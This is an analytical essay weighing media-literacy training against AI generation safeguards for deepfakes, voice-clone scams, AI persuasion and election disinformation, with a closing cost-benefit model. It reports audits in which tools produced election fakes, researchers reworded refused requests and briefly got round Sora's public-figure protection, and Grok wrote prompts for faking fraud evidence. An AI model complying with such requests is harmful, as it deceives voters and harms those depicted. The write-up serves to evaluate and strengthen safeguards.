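A short warning can weaken the effect of open persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Participants then talked to GPT-4.1 about housing or to Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions. Without the warning, their views moved by about 8 points on a 100-point scale. The warning cut this change by 48%. A more specific warning, which also revealed the side the chatbot would take, worked no better than the general one. Neither warning significantly reduced participants' overall trust in AI.

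In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a notice that disclosed the chatbot's persuasive intent reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with an otherwise identical notice that did not. Conventional advertising labels seem to be weaker. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two experiments in which chatbots steered 2,012 people towards sponsored products, and concludes that labels modelled on those in online shops were not enough to make the steering apparent.

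Halving persuasion is a good result for a warning of a few sentences, but it does not necessarily mean that people judge arguments better. Orchinik and Rand chose questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so their experiments cannot show whether warned people still accept a chatbot's sound arguments. Chatbots can also correct falsehoods, as GPT-4o did when it prebunked American election rumours, and a general warning might weaken those corrections. In Carey and colleagues' experiment, adding a warning to facts about election security made the facts less useful to Republicans.

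The participants also read the warning just before the conversation, and the researchers measured its effect straight afterwards. Outside an experiment, the company that runs the chatbot is best placed to show a warning at that moment. A company that wanted to influence its users in secret would not show one, and the effect of a school lesson would have to last for years instead of minutes. All of these political experiments with warnings recruited Americans online, so they provide little evidence of how a first-time internet user in a village would respond.

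### Cloned voices and scam messages

People are poor at recognising cloned voices. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes experiments in which people judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right about 60% of the time.

AI voices in scam calls may be even harder to recognise. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners who heard 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls did worse than chance, mistaking many AI voices for human and many human voices for AI. They listened for hesitations, pauses and emotion, which speech software increasingly reproduces.

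Knowing a speaker's voice is not much protection against deepfakes. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that many studies found detection accuracy between 60% and 80%. But in one study that cloned the voice of a professor the participants knew, they identified the clone as fake only 37% of the time. A parent who hears a clone of their daughter's voice asking for money is in a similar position. The paper also cites one study in which training sessions improved people's accuracy, and three in which a background in computing made no difference.

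AI-written phishing poses the same problem as deepfakes. Security training has long taught people to look for clumsy grammar and spelling mistakes, which language models rarely make. The request itself is still suspicious if it asks for a password, an urgent payment or a change of bank details. Calling back on a known number works equally well against a voice clone, a human impersonator and a badly written email.

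None of these voice studies measured whether training stops people from handing over money. A review cited by Kristal and Davidai found that financial education did little to change behaviour, but a callback rule is simpler than a course on mortgages. It needs no reading, so it could suit places where literacy is low. However, people have to remember it during a frightening call, while the caller tries to keep them on the line.

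## Harm that remains when the audience knows the content is fake

A fake sexual image harms the person in it whether or not viewers believe it is real, and a forged confession can damage someone's reputation even among viewers who know it is forged. Yet most lessons against misinformation are based on the idea that people who recognise a falsehood are safe from it. That is true of a voice-clone scam, which works only if the person called believes the voice, so calling back on a known number defeats it.

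### Judging a man by a confession he never made

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments on how deepfakes affect people who have been told they are fake. In the first two, Americans watched a one-minute clip in which a fictional local official, John Carter, seemed to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Some first read a warning that the clip had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video". A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession, so they had no evidence about whether he had taken a bribe.

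In the third experiment, British participants watched an AI-generated vegan influencer confess that someone had seen her eating meat. In all three experiments, participants rated guilt on a seven-point scale with "impossible to say" in the middle, then explained their answer. The table shows the share who leaned towards guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Experiment | No warning | Warned that the video was fake | Warned, and thought it was fake | Confession drowned out |
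|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, 175 people | not tested | 53% | 54% | 12% |
| Bribe, 275 people | 86% | 47% | 45% | 10% |
| Influencer, 223 people | 88% | 56% | 50% | not tested |

In the second experiment, the 45% also covers people who had read only a general warning that deepfakes exist.

About half of the participants warned about the deepfake confession still relied on it (84 of 159 across the three warned groups), although Clark and Lewandowsky write that most did. In the second experiment, the warning removed about half of the video's influence, measured against the group that never heard the confession. Teaching people to recognise such a clip would probably work no better than telling them outright that it is fake.

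The researchers note a weakness in their design: participants had to judge a made-up man based on a made-up clip, and some may have lost track of what counted as evidence inside the story. No participant's written explanation showed this confusion, but the researchers cannot rule it out.

In the table, "thought" also covers "maybe" answers, which the researchers grouped with "probably" and "definitely". Someone who thinks a clip is maybe fake can think the man is maybe guilty without contradicting themselves, so the share of people who are sure a clip is fake and still treat it as evidence could be well below half.

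The general warning lowered reliance on the fake confession from 86% to 63%, although it did not make people more likely to think that clip was a deepfake. It also lowered reliance on a genuine recording of the same confession, from 90% to 82%. This looks like the blanket doubt that some literacy tips produce. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings.

They also put the specific warning on the genuine recording, which comes close to a test of the liar's dividend. The false label cut reliance on the real bribery confession from 90% to 66%. With the influencer, the same label made little difference (83% against 79%).

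### Why a warning leaves something behind

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, including Clark and Lewandowsky, tested the idea on larger samples in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026). In each of two experiments, 1,250 people in the UK read about a fictional hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake in which a witness named a local politician as the driver. Some of these viewers first read that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and was "likely to be false".

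The warning made people blame the politician less, but they still blamed him more than people who had only read about the crash did. In the second experiment, a voice-over introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with old fraud convictions. Even the warning and the fraud convictions together removed only about half of the video's effect.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike a gap in a story. People who discount the witness are left with a crime and no culprit, and the politician is the only suspect named. Some remaining suspicion was also reasonable, because the warning described the accusation only as "likely" to be false.

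If the explanation is right, corrections should work better when they replace the false story with a true one. After the false bulletin about Catherine Connolly, the Irish authorities could tell voters both that the clip was fake and that polling would go ahead on Friday. A politician falsely accused of taking a bribe can usually only deny it.

### Politicians whom viewers already know

A fictional official has no past record that viewers can compare with a fake. Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and three colleagues used real politicians instead in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). The study appeared online in *Communication Research* in March 2026, but the researchers did the fieldwork in 2021. Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026) describes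 how the study worked.

More than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands took part, some watching a genuine political address and others a deepfake. In the American fake, the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the rioters who broke into the Capitol. In the Dutch one, the moderate Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma gave an extreme speech against immigration.

Viewers found the fakes far less believable than the genuine speeches, yet their opinion of Pelosi and Buma still fell. It fell most among the politicians' own supporters, since people who already disliked them had a low opinion to begin with. The clips did not change broader political views. For example, Americans who watched the Pelosi video did not become more supportive of the riot.

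Before watching, some participants read media literacy tips on questioning sources and spotting fabricated news. The tips made almost no measurable difference because most viewers already doubted the clips. Other participants read a point-by-point fact-check afterwards, which made them believe the video even less but did not restore the politician's reputation.

The researchers surveyed people at the start, two days later, and five days after the start. By the last survey, the negative feelings had largely faded. A politician in the middle of a term could probably wait for that to happen, but a candidate might not have time, since the Irish video appeared three days before the vote. Seeing the clip twice also deepened the damage among Americans, and a hostile campaign could post a clip every day.

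These fakes were fairly crude. They had small visual glitches, actors imitated the voices, and the politicians spoke wildly out of character. Subtler fakes made with current tools might fool more people and have longer-lasting effects on them. Hameleers and his colleagues want to repeat the work during a live campaign, when a clip would have to compete with other news.

The effect on reputation therefore limits what literacy can do, but only modestly. It lasted only days in the one study that tracked it over time, and the larger effects come from experiments about made-up people.

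### Images made without consent

Sexual deepfakes are a much clearer case. Someone who orders a fake nude of a colleague from a "nudification" app knows that it is fake, and so may everyone he sends it to. The colleague has still lost control over how others see her body. In the recitals (explanatory preamble) to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council call such material "sexual violence and abuse against individuals, in particular women". They list damage to victims' dignity, autonomy and private life, as well as psychological harm that may be lasting. They also write that these tools "enable abuse at scale", but give no figures.

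The same recitals cover sexual images of children, including wholly synthetic ones. The legislators are concerned that such images normalise and perpetuate sexual violence against children, and this concern applies even when viewers know the images are not photographs.

Harassment and blackmail can work in the same way. Someone who receives a fake sexual video of herself knows that it never happened, but she is afraid of who else will see it.

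Media literacy can help a little here. An employer or relative who believes the video is real harms the victim further, and people who know how easy such videos are to make are less likely to believe them. A blackmailer's threat is also somewhat weaker if the victim expects people to believe her when she says the video is fake. But she would still have to live with other people watching it, and she may have to prove to each of them that it is fake.

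Schools could also teach pupils not to make or share such images. That lesson would be about how to treat other people and would be aimed at possible offenders. The media literacy and prebunking trials described so far did not test it, so they provide no evidence about whether it would work.

### What the EU banned and what it relaxed

The EU has chosen to deal with this abuse at the source. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, so it is too early to know how well they work.

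The new Article 5(1)(ba) bans marketing, putting into service or using an AI system that creates or alters "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or that person engaged in sexual activity. The ban applies unless the person's consent is "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". Point (bb) bans AI systems that create or alter child sexual abuse material, with an exception for lawful work such as criminal investigations.

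Whether the ban applies depends on consent, regardless of whether anyone is deceived, so a developer could not avoid it by labeling every picture "AI-generated."

The ban covers some general-purpose systems as well as apps built to undress people. A general-purpose system falls under it if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get "without requiring significant technical modification", and if the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures". In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council list examples of suitable measures, including refusal training, output filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. All the listed measures are ones that providers take, and none involves educating the public.

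This ban also restricts honest users less than a filter on political deepfakes would. It does not cover cartoonish images, pictures that do not show an identifiable person, medical uses or anything made with consent, and a satirist can mock a minister without a realistic image of the minister's naked body. The legislators accept that the ban interferes with freedom of expression but argue that it is tailored closely enough to justify the interference.

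The same regulation softened a duty concerning the "AI literacy" of companies' staff and others who operate AI on their behalf, not of the public. Article 4 of the AI Act had required companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among these people, but the new text "does not require providers or deployers to guarantee any specific level" in any individual. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) expects that companies will have to document their training but not certify each employee's competence.

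This duty concerns whether, for example, a bank's employees understand the AI system they use to assess loans. It never covered whether voters, pupils or people scrolling through Facebook can judge a rumour. Legislators said they relaxed it to reduce the burden on companies, especially small ones. The omnibus did not replace public education with filters, and it is no evidence that the EU thinks media literacy fails.

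An earlier draft would have gone further, replacing the companies' duty with an instruction to governments and the European Commission to encourage training. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a working paper, Estonia objected to shifting the duty away from companies, and the final text keeps the duty on them. In the same paper, Belgium, Ireland and Slovenia supported Spain's proposal to add a ban on sexual deepfakes. Finland opposed adding new prohibitions because they could delay the rest of the package.

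EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argued that the omnibus weakened the literacy safeguard and that legislators had rushed the bans through the wrong procedure, when the AI Act already provided a way to review its list of prohibited practices. It also complained that companies may go on exporting systems that the EU prohibits. Victims outside Europe therefore gain protection only if developers apply the same safeguards everywhere.

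For deepfakes that show politicians saying things they never said, the EU relies mainly on disclosure that the content is artificial. Clark and Lewandowsky think their results show that disclosure is not enough and that legislators should consider removing or prohibiting such videos. Their evidence supports looking for something stronger than a label, but the case for a ban is weaker here than for sexual deepfakes. It is uncertain how much a political deepfake influences viewers who know it is fake, and the effect may disappear within a week. A ban would also cover satire that the audience understands.

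## What generation safeguards achieve

The EU banned sexual deepfakes on the assumption that developers can stop their tools from making them. People who want developers to be mainly responsible for preventing harm assume the same about forged news bulletins. Most tests of this assumption have no control group, so they are less rigorous than the best literacy trials. Researchers usually audit a safeguard by sending a tool requests it should refuse and counting how many it fulfils. This shows how often the tool makes the forgery, but not whether anyone would have believed it or whether the forger would have made it elsewhere.

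### Refusals and filters

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on example requests paired with the responses they want. The model applies these examples imperfectly to new requests. Rescorla points out that even a system's designers cannot reliably predict its response to a new request, and that many models respond differently to the same request at different times. A filter instead scores each request or output by how likely it is to break a rule, and blocks everything above a cut-off. If the developer lowers the cut-off, the filter blocks more forgeries but also more satire.

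Text safeguards do well in developers' own tests. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test in which Claude models received 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests about elections. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. In longer simulated conversations that imitated the tactics of an influence operation, the rates fell to 94% and 90%, respectively.

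A score of 90% is less reassuring when someone keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of getting help, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and the company may close the account before the tenth.

Anthropic also compared models with and without safeguards by asking them to plan and run an influence campaign without human help. This is the closest evidence here to a controlled trial. Its latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards, but without them Opus 4.7 and the more powerful Mythos Preview completed more than half. Anthropic judged that even the models without safeguards would need substantial human direction in a real campaign.

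Safeguards on models that generate images, video or audio, which Anthropic doesn't offer, did much worse than those on chatbots. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests that the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, ran between February and August 2026. Six chatbots consistently rejected false claims about rigged voting machines and mass fraud, even under pressure. But every tool that the researchers asked for fake images, video or audio produced convincing ones, including a picture of someone stuffing a drop box with ballots and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters.

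Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, reran the tests on six image generators in October and found real improvement only at OpenAI. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April. According to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026), Google's Gemini made more realistic images than in the spring and no longer marked them visibly, but kept an invisible watermark. Safeguards can therefore weaken from one version to the next, and people who had learned to look for Gemini's visible mark could no longer rely on it.

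OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) explains that the company's tools now produce cartoons when users request pictures of election interference or pictures that may discourage voting. This improves on refusing, because a cartoon of a ballot-stuffer can still make a satirist's point while viewers are unlikely to mistake it for evidence.

The company announced this on 20 October. Eight days later, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new image generator had produced images spreading false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. The two results may be compatible, because the cartoon rule covers the voting process and may not cover a picture that embarrasses a candidate. In December, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026)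 reported that the company's tool readily made fake front pages of real newspapers carrying false claims about European leaders. The Irish forger used RTÉ's name for the same purpose.

Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI’s Sora*, tested the video generator Sora 2 two weeks after its release. They took 20 false claims that had recently spread online and asked for a video of each one, rewording the request up to twice if Sora refused. Sora made 11 of the videos on the first attempt and 16 in total, most of them styled as news broadcasts. It made videos of all five claims that came from Russian influence operations.

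The 80% figure partly reflects how the researchers chose the claims. They left out six that centred on named public officials, because Sora's policy was to refuse those. If Sora had refused all six, the rate would have been 16 out of 26, or 62%. The researchers did get around the protection for public figures on 10 October, obtaining videos that resembled Ukraine's president, but the workaround no longer worked five days later. Developers can repair a safeguard for every user at once, whereas teachers have to reach their former pupils again to correct an outdated lesson.

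Percentages from different auditors can't be compared to show a trend, because each auditor writes its own requests and decides how hard to push after a refusal. *Fake Image Factories*, a 2024 test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, found that popular image generators made election disinformation in 41% of cases. A higher figure from another auditor's later test wouldn't mean that safeguards had become weaker.

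### Legitimate requests and other languages

The Brennan Center and NewsGuard counts include only requests that a tool should refuse, so a tool that refused everything would get a perfect score. Literacy trials that use only false headlines have the same flaw. Anthropic's test avoids it by including legitimate requests, such as help with campaign material. Sonnet 4.6 scored 99.8%, or about one mistake in 600, so it must have refused very few of the legitimate requests. Borderline requests, such as a comedian's imitation of a minister, are harder to judge, and a score on clear cases is a poor guide to how a model handles them.

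Companies also have reasons not to make their safeguards too strict. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, notes that critics on the American right accuse AI companies of bias against conservatives. When OpenAI and Anthropic measure their models' bias, both count refusing to discuss some political topics as a fault.

Less is known about how safeguards perform in the languages most relevant to the literacy trials. Filters learn from examples, and developers have far more examples in English than in Hausa, so the refusal rates above may not hold for requests in Hindi, Hausa or Bengali. If refusal rates are lower in those languages, safeguards are weaker in the places where villagers gained nothing from hearing tips read aloud.

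Two American projects compared chatbots' answers across languages, but they covered only English and Spanish and measured accuracy, not refusals. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by the think tank ISD, collected 2,400 answers to election questions from six models. In English, 29% of the answers to ordinary voting questions were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. GPT-5.5 gave complete and accurate answers 89% of the time, and Meta's Muse Spark 61%. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports "significant gaps" between English and Spanish answers in a set of 151,872. Spanish is one of the best-documented languages on the internet, so the gaps may be wider for smaller languages.

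Filters that check the finished image should depend less on language than filters that check the prompt, because a cloned newsreader has the same face whether the forger typed in Bengali or English. Filters that check her speech or a text-only scam message still depend on language.

### Account monitoring

Companies that monitor accounts flag suspicious ones with automated classifiers, and investigators decide whether to shut them down. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 false news stories for small and medium-sized outlets around the world.

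Monitoring worked here where media literacy would probably have failed. Ahmed reports that Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the stories seemed so authentic that legitimate outlets were publishing them. A reader who looked up the outlet, as many courses advise, would have found a real newspaper. OpenAI had the accounts behind the stories, but it acted only after some stories had reached readers. Such delays are usual with monitoring, because a pattern has to build up first.

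Nobody can tell from such reports what share of operations the companies catch. OpenAI has published its findings regularly since February 2024, but it can count only the campaigns it noticed. Bernard notes that a recent Google bulletin on influence operations does not mention any that used Google's own generative tools. That could mean that few people misused the tools, or that Google missed the misuse or reported it elsewhere.

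### Provenance marking

OpenAI now marks the images its tools make in two ways. Signed C2PA metadata can carry detailed information about where a file came from, but it can get lost when people copy or repost the file. An invisible SynthID watermark carries less information but can survive a screenshot. OpenAI calls such marks an incomplete solution to election deception and warns on the help page for its checking tool that people can strip them.

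People can also remove visible marks. Rubinson and Chomnalez found that a free online tool erased the moving Sora logo from a video in about four minutes, leaving some blurring. Forgers may not need to remove the logo at all. Three Sora videos that supposedly showed police pepper-spraying protesters in October 2025 spread with the logo intact, drew millions of views, and seem to have convinced many viewers. A short lesson on what the logo means might have helped those viewers more than general advice on spotting fakes.

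Some people who doubt a clip will ask a chatbot about it. NewsGuard tested three chatbots on 20 Sora videos that advanced false claims, with and without the visible logo. The Decoder reports the results for the videos without the logo and believes the models were Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

| Chatbot | Missed with the logo | Missed after its removal |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 30% | 95% |
| ChatGPT | 7.5% | 92.5% |
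| Gemini | 0% | 78% |

ChatGPT missed nearly all the unmarked videos, although its own developer had made the tool that produced them. The Brennan Center's researchers found a similar problem with images. *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that chatbots sometimes described AI images as real photographs and invented stories about the events they showed. A wrong answer from a chatbot may do more harm than no answer, because the person asking is trying to check the content, as media literacy courses teach.

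California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires companies to mark the images they generate with provenance data and to offer free detection tools. Two months later, *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found that most chatbots were not checking for these marks. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center told Hendrix that the law doesn't require companies to make their marks readable by other companies' tools. Google's public detector partly fills that gap by reading marks from several companies.

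Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating audio, images, video or text to mark the output, in a machine-readable form, as artificially generated or manipulated. According to Lewis Silkin, systems that went on the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that date, and older ones by 2 December 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes the later date as a last-minute compromise. The European Commission had proposed February 2027, and the European Parliament November 2026.

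It is too early to measure the effect of either law, though the EU's rule could make it much easier for platforms to label AI content automatically.

### Where refused users can go

The audits suggest that people refused by one tool can often find another that complies. The Brennan researchers asked chatbots to write 100 prompts for producing fake evidence of election fraud. Most refused, saying this would help spread disinformation, but Grok wrote them. In one test it explained that its rules did not list election disinformation as a disallowed activity. Bernard found that xAI, Grok's developer, had no clear election policy in June 2026.

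Open-weight models are a more lasting problem because their developers cannot block anyone from using them. Rescorla names DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi as capable examples and notes that the cheapest models run on an ordinary laptop, though the most capable need specialised hardware. For written propaganda, a refusal may therefore delay a forger only for as long as it takes to switch models.

Realistic video may be different, because closed generators fooled reviewers more often than open ones in Liang and colleagues' tests of crisis footage. If every closed tool had refused, a forger would have had to settle for a slightly less convincing fake. Developers therefore have a reason to act together, since a refusal by one closed tool achieves little if its rivals comply.

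The audits described here record only the tool's response, so they provide no estimate of displacement. Estimating it would require knowing whether people give up after a refusal, reword the request, or move to a tool that allows it. Developers can see when users reword a request, but not when they switch to another tool. The auditors are a poor guide to ordinary users because their job was to keep trying. A teenager who wants to embarrass a teacher may give up after one refusal, while an intelligence service won't. Displacement is therefore likely to be lowest among casual offenders, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's concession that refusals slow them down.

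### What developers promise

OpenAI once treated persuasion as one of the most serious risks of its models. Its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, originally tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity; chemical, biological and nuclear threats; and model autonomy. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, and the categories in its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion when the company stopped testing for it specifically.

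OpenAI now addresses persuasion through other measures. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, prohibits them from manipulating users. Its usage rules restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigators look for influence operations. The difference matters most before launch, because OpenAI cannot release a model that reaches the "High" level in a tracked category until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Greater persuasive ability no longer triggers that requirement.

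OpenAI's new Preparedness Framework reserves tracking for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Most political persuasion arguably fails the last test because people can hear the other side later, but a lie that keeps voters at home meets it because a correction after the polls close comes too late. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that persuasion had not even become a research category, which the framework uses for risks that OpenAI is still working out how to measure. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

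For the 2026 elections, OpenAI banned political adverts on its platform and the use of its tools for "scaled campaign messaging" supporting or opposing a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may still use the tools for internal briefings, translation and everyday writing. Anthropic prohibits deceptive campaigns, fake content meant to influence politics, and misleading information about how to vote.

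Other companies promised less about the content their models make. Bernard's comparison, published in June, found that Google's election statement described its rules for search, adverts and YouTube but not what stops people from making deceptive content with Gemini or its video tool Veo. Meta's statement covered labels and influence campaigns on its platforms but not safeguards in Meta AI. Google and Meta are also the two companies whose image tools did worse in the October retest. Two cases are too few to establish a link, and OpenAI's poor result with NewsGuard shows that a detailed statement doesn't guarantee a strong safeguard. Several of the promises also apply only to particular elections. OpenAI and Anthropic built voter information features for the United States and planned versions for Brazil, but these leave out most of the countries where literacy is lowest.

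### Fewer fakes and less harm

An audit can show that a tool refuses a request, and Anthropic's comparison shows that safeguards are the reason. But none of the studies described here links a safeguard to fewer deceived voters, fewer scam victims or less abuse. This gap is as serious as the one in media literacy research, which has measured beliefs and sharing but seldom votes or losses. In one respect the gap in safeguard research is worse, because literacy trials at least measure effects on the audience.

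Counts of fakes in circulation don't show what safeguards achieve either. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that nearly a quarter of what the British fact-checking charity checks is now AI-generated, but that share might have been higher without safeguards, or the same. NewsGuard had recorded 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the US midterms by 26 October, but its count includes falsehoods made without AI.

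Supporters of safeguards might cite the 2024 elections, when the disaster that many people predicted did not happen. Simon and Altay, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, attribute this to how people consume information and whom they trust, which would have protected voters even if every model had complied with every request. Safeguards may have helped too, but the outcome alone doesn't show whether they did.

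Developers could run a better test than outsiders can. OpenAI could have introduced its cartoon rule in some countries a few weeks before others and compared how many realistic election fakes fact-checkers and platforms found in each group. Marks would identify fakes made with its own tools, and the company already says it can trace videos back to Sora. If its fakes became rarer while the total stayed the same, that would suggest people had switched to other tools. If the total fell, the rule would have reduced the supply of fakes, and researchers could then ask whether fewer people had believed something false.

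## How much harm each defence removes, and what follows for safeguard design

Nobody has measured how much harm either literacy lessons or generation safeguards prevent, so any comparison between them rests on guesses. Stating those guesses openly shows which unknown figures could change a developer's decision. Every input in the following calculation is an assumption, some informed by trials and audits and the rest by judgement alone.

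### What each defence removes

A literacy programme loses some of its effect at every step. It misses some people, and some of those it teaches still believe the falsehood, forget the lesson or never use it in daily life. For harm that depends on belief:

literacy share = c × r × s × t

A safeguard loses some of its effect too, because forgers use tools that lack it, get round it, or move elsewhere after a refusal:

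safeguard share = m × g × (1 − d)

| Input | Meaning | Assumed value | What guides the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | Coverage: share of people taught | 0.2 (cautious) or 0.8 (generous) | Judgement |
| r | Fall in false belief among them | 0.15 or 0.3 | About 0.1 for tips in India, 0.16 to 0.4 for the Bihar course |
| s | Persistence: share of the effect that lasts until people need it | 0.5 or 0.8 | Half after eight days for a short text, 0.8 after four months in Bihar |
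| t | Transfer: share that carries over to real life | 0.5 or 0.8 | Judgement; Moonshot assumed a sixth for adverts |
| m | Share of harmful generation on tools with the safeguard | 0.6 | Judgement |
| g | Share of that generation the safeguard blocks | 0.7 | Over 0.9 for text in Anthropic's tests, much less for video |
| d | Displacement: share of blocked misuse that moves to another tool | 0.5 or 0.8 | Judgement |

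With the cautious values, literacy removes 0.2 × 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0075, or 0.75% of the harm that depends on belief. Safeguards remove 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21, or 21%. With the generous values, literacy removes 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 15.4%, which is still less than 21%. But if 80% of blocked misuse moves to another tool, safeguards remove only 8.4%, less than literacy does with the generous values.

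The generous values imply that a taught person believes 19% fewer falsehoods in daily life, which is close to the most that anyone could hope for. In *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (2022), Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues simulated how false election stories spread on Twitter. They thought that prompts to share more carefully were unlikely to have effects far beyond 20% "without a major breakthrough in information literacy or social psychology".

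Literacy can act only on the fakes that safeguards let through, so the two shares multiply:

harm left = (1 − literacy share) × (1 − safeguard share)

| Literacy | Displacement | Harm left with both | Harm added by dropping the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 78.4% | 20.8 points |
| Generous | 50% | 66.9% | 17.8 points |
| Cautious | 80% | 90.9% | 8.3 points |
| Generous | 80% | 77.5% | 7.1 points |

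Without a literacy programme, dropping the safeguard would add 21 points at 50% displacement and 8.4 points at 80%. Literacy therefore lowers a safeguard's value only by the share of harm that literacy removes, which is less than 1% with the cautious values.

### When training could replace a safeguard

Literacy removes more harm than a safeguard when c × r × s × t is greater than m × g × (1 − d). With the other inputs unchanged, this happens once displacement exceeds about 63% for the generous literacy programme and 98% for the cautious one. The result also depends on the share that a safeguard blocks, which NewsGuard's test of Sora suggests is about 0.4 for fake news videos, even if Sora would have refused every request about a named official. At that value, safeguards would remove 12% of the harm, less than the generous programme.

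A programme that removes more harm than a safeguard still doesn't replace it, because the two together remove more than either alone.

But safeguards also have costs, mainly the honest requests they block. A developer should keep one as long as:

H × safeguard share × (1 − literacy share) > K

H is the harm with no defences, and K is the cost of the safeguard. Suppose a filter prevents €100,000 of harm a year among an untrained public and costs €90,000 in blocked satire and other lost work. After the cautious programme, the filter prevents €99,250 of harm, so the developer should keep it. After the generous programme, it prevents €84,600, so the developer should loosen or drop it.

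Training changes this decision only when a filter's costs are already within 1% of its benefits under the cautious values, or within about 15% under the generous ones. Bernardi and colleagues argue that a society that adapts to AI can allow more of its beneficial uses, but literacy alone seems to allow very few more.

### Harm that training misses

If b is the share of harm that depends on belief, literacy removes only b × c × r × s × t of the total. For a forged confession, b might be about a half, because a warning removed about half of the video's influence in Clark and Lewandowsky's bribery experiment. The generous programme would then remove 7.7% of the harm. For sexual deepfakes, b might be a tenth, and the programme would remove 1.5%.

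Average coverage can also overstate how much harm a programme removes, because volunteers, students and people who are often online are the easiest to teach but may not be the people whom falsehoods harm most. If a programme reaches 20% of the population but those people would have suffered only 10% of the harm, c should be 0.1, and the cautious programme removes less than 0.4% of the harm.

If a developer dropped a safeguard because the national average looked good, the people who had missed the course would lose the most. Under the generous values, the harm they face would rise from 79% to 100% of its original level. Someone who had taken the course would face 81%.

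Sometimes it is the people around the victim who need the lesson. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) reports interviews in which women said that few people around them understood deepfakes. One participant, who works for an NGO and has travelled across the country, said that most people don't know such content can exist. Participants thought this led people to believe manipulated images and delayed any response. When someone forges a picture of a woman, her own training does little to protect her, so coverage means the share of her relatives, neighbours and employers who have had a lesson.

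### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation favours safeguards in one important way, because it discounts literacy for failing to carry over to real life but assumes that blocking a fifth of the fakes prevents a fifth of the harm. If Simon, Altay and Mercier are right that people who want falsehoods already have plenty, blocking some fakes may prevent much less harm than that. At 50% displacement, the generous programme would prevent more harm than safeguards if each 1% cut in fakes reduced harm by less than about 0.73%.

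It also leaves out how posts spread. In Bak-Coleman and colleagues' simulation, cutting everyone's sharing by 5% reduced total engagement with false stories by 15%, and a 10% cut reduced it by 26%, because each prevented share also prevents later ones. A literacy programme that made people share less could benefit in the same way. But even tripling the cautious programme's effect would remove only a little over 2% of the harm, and the field trials found little change in what people share.

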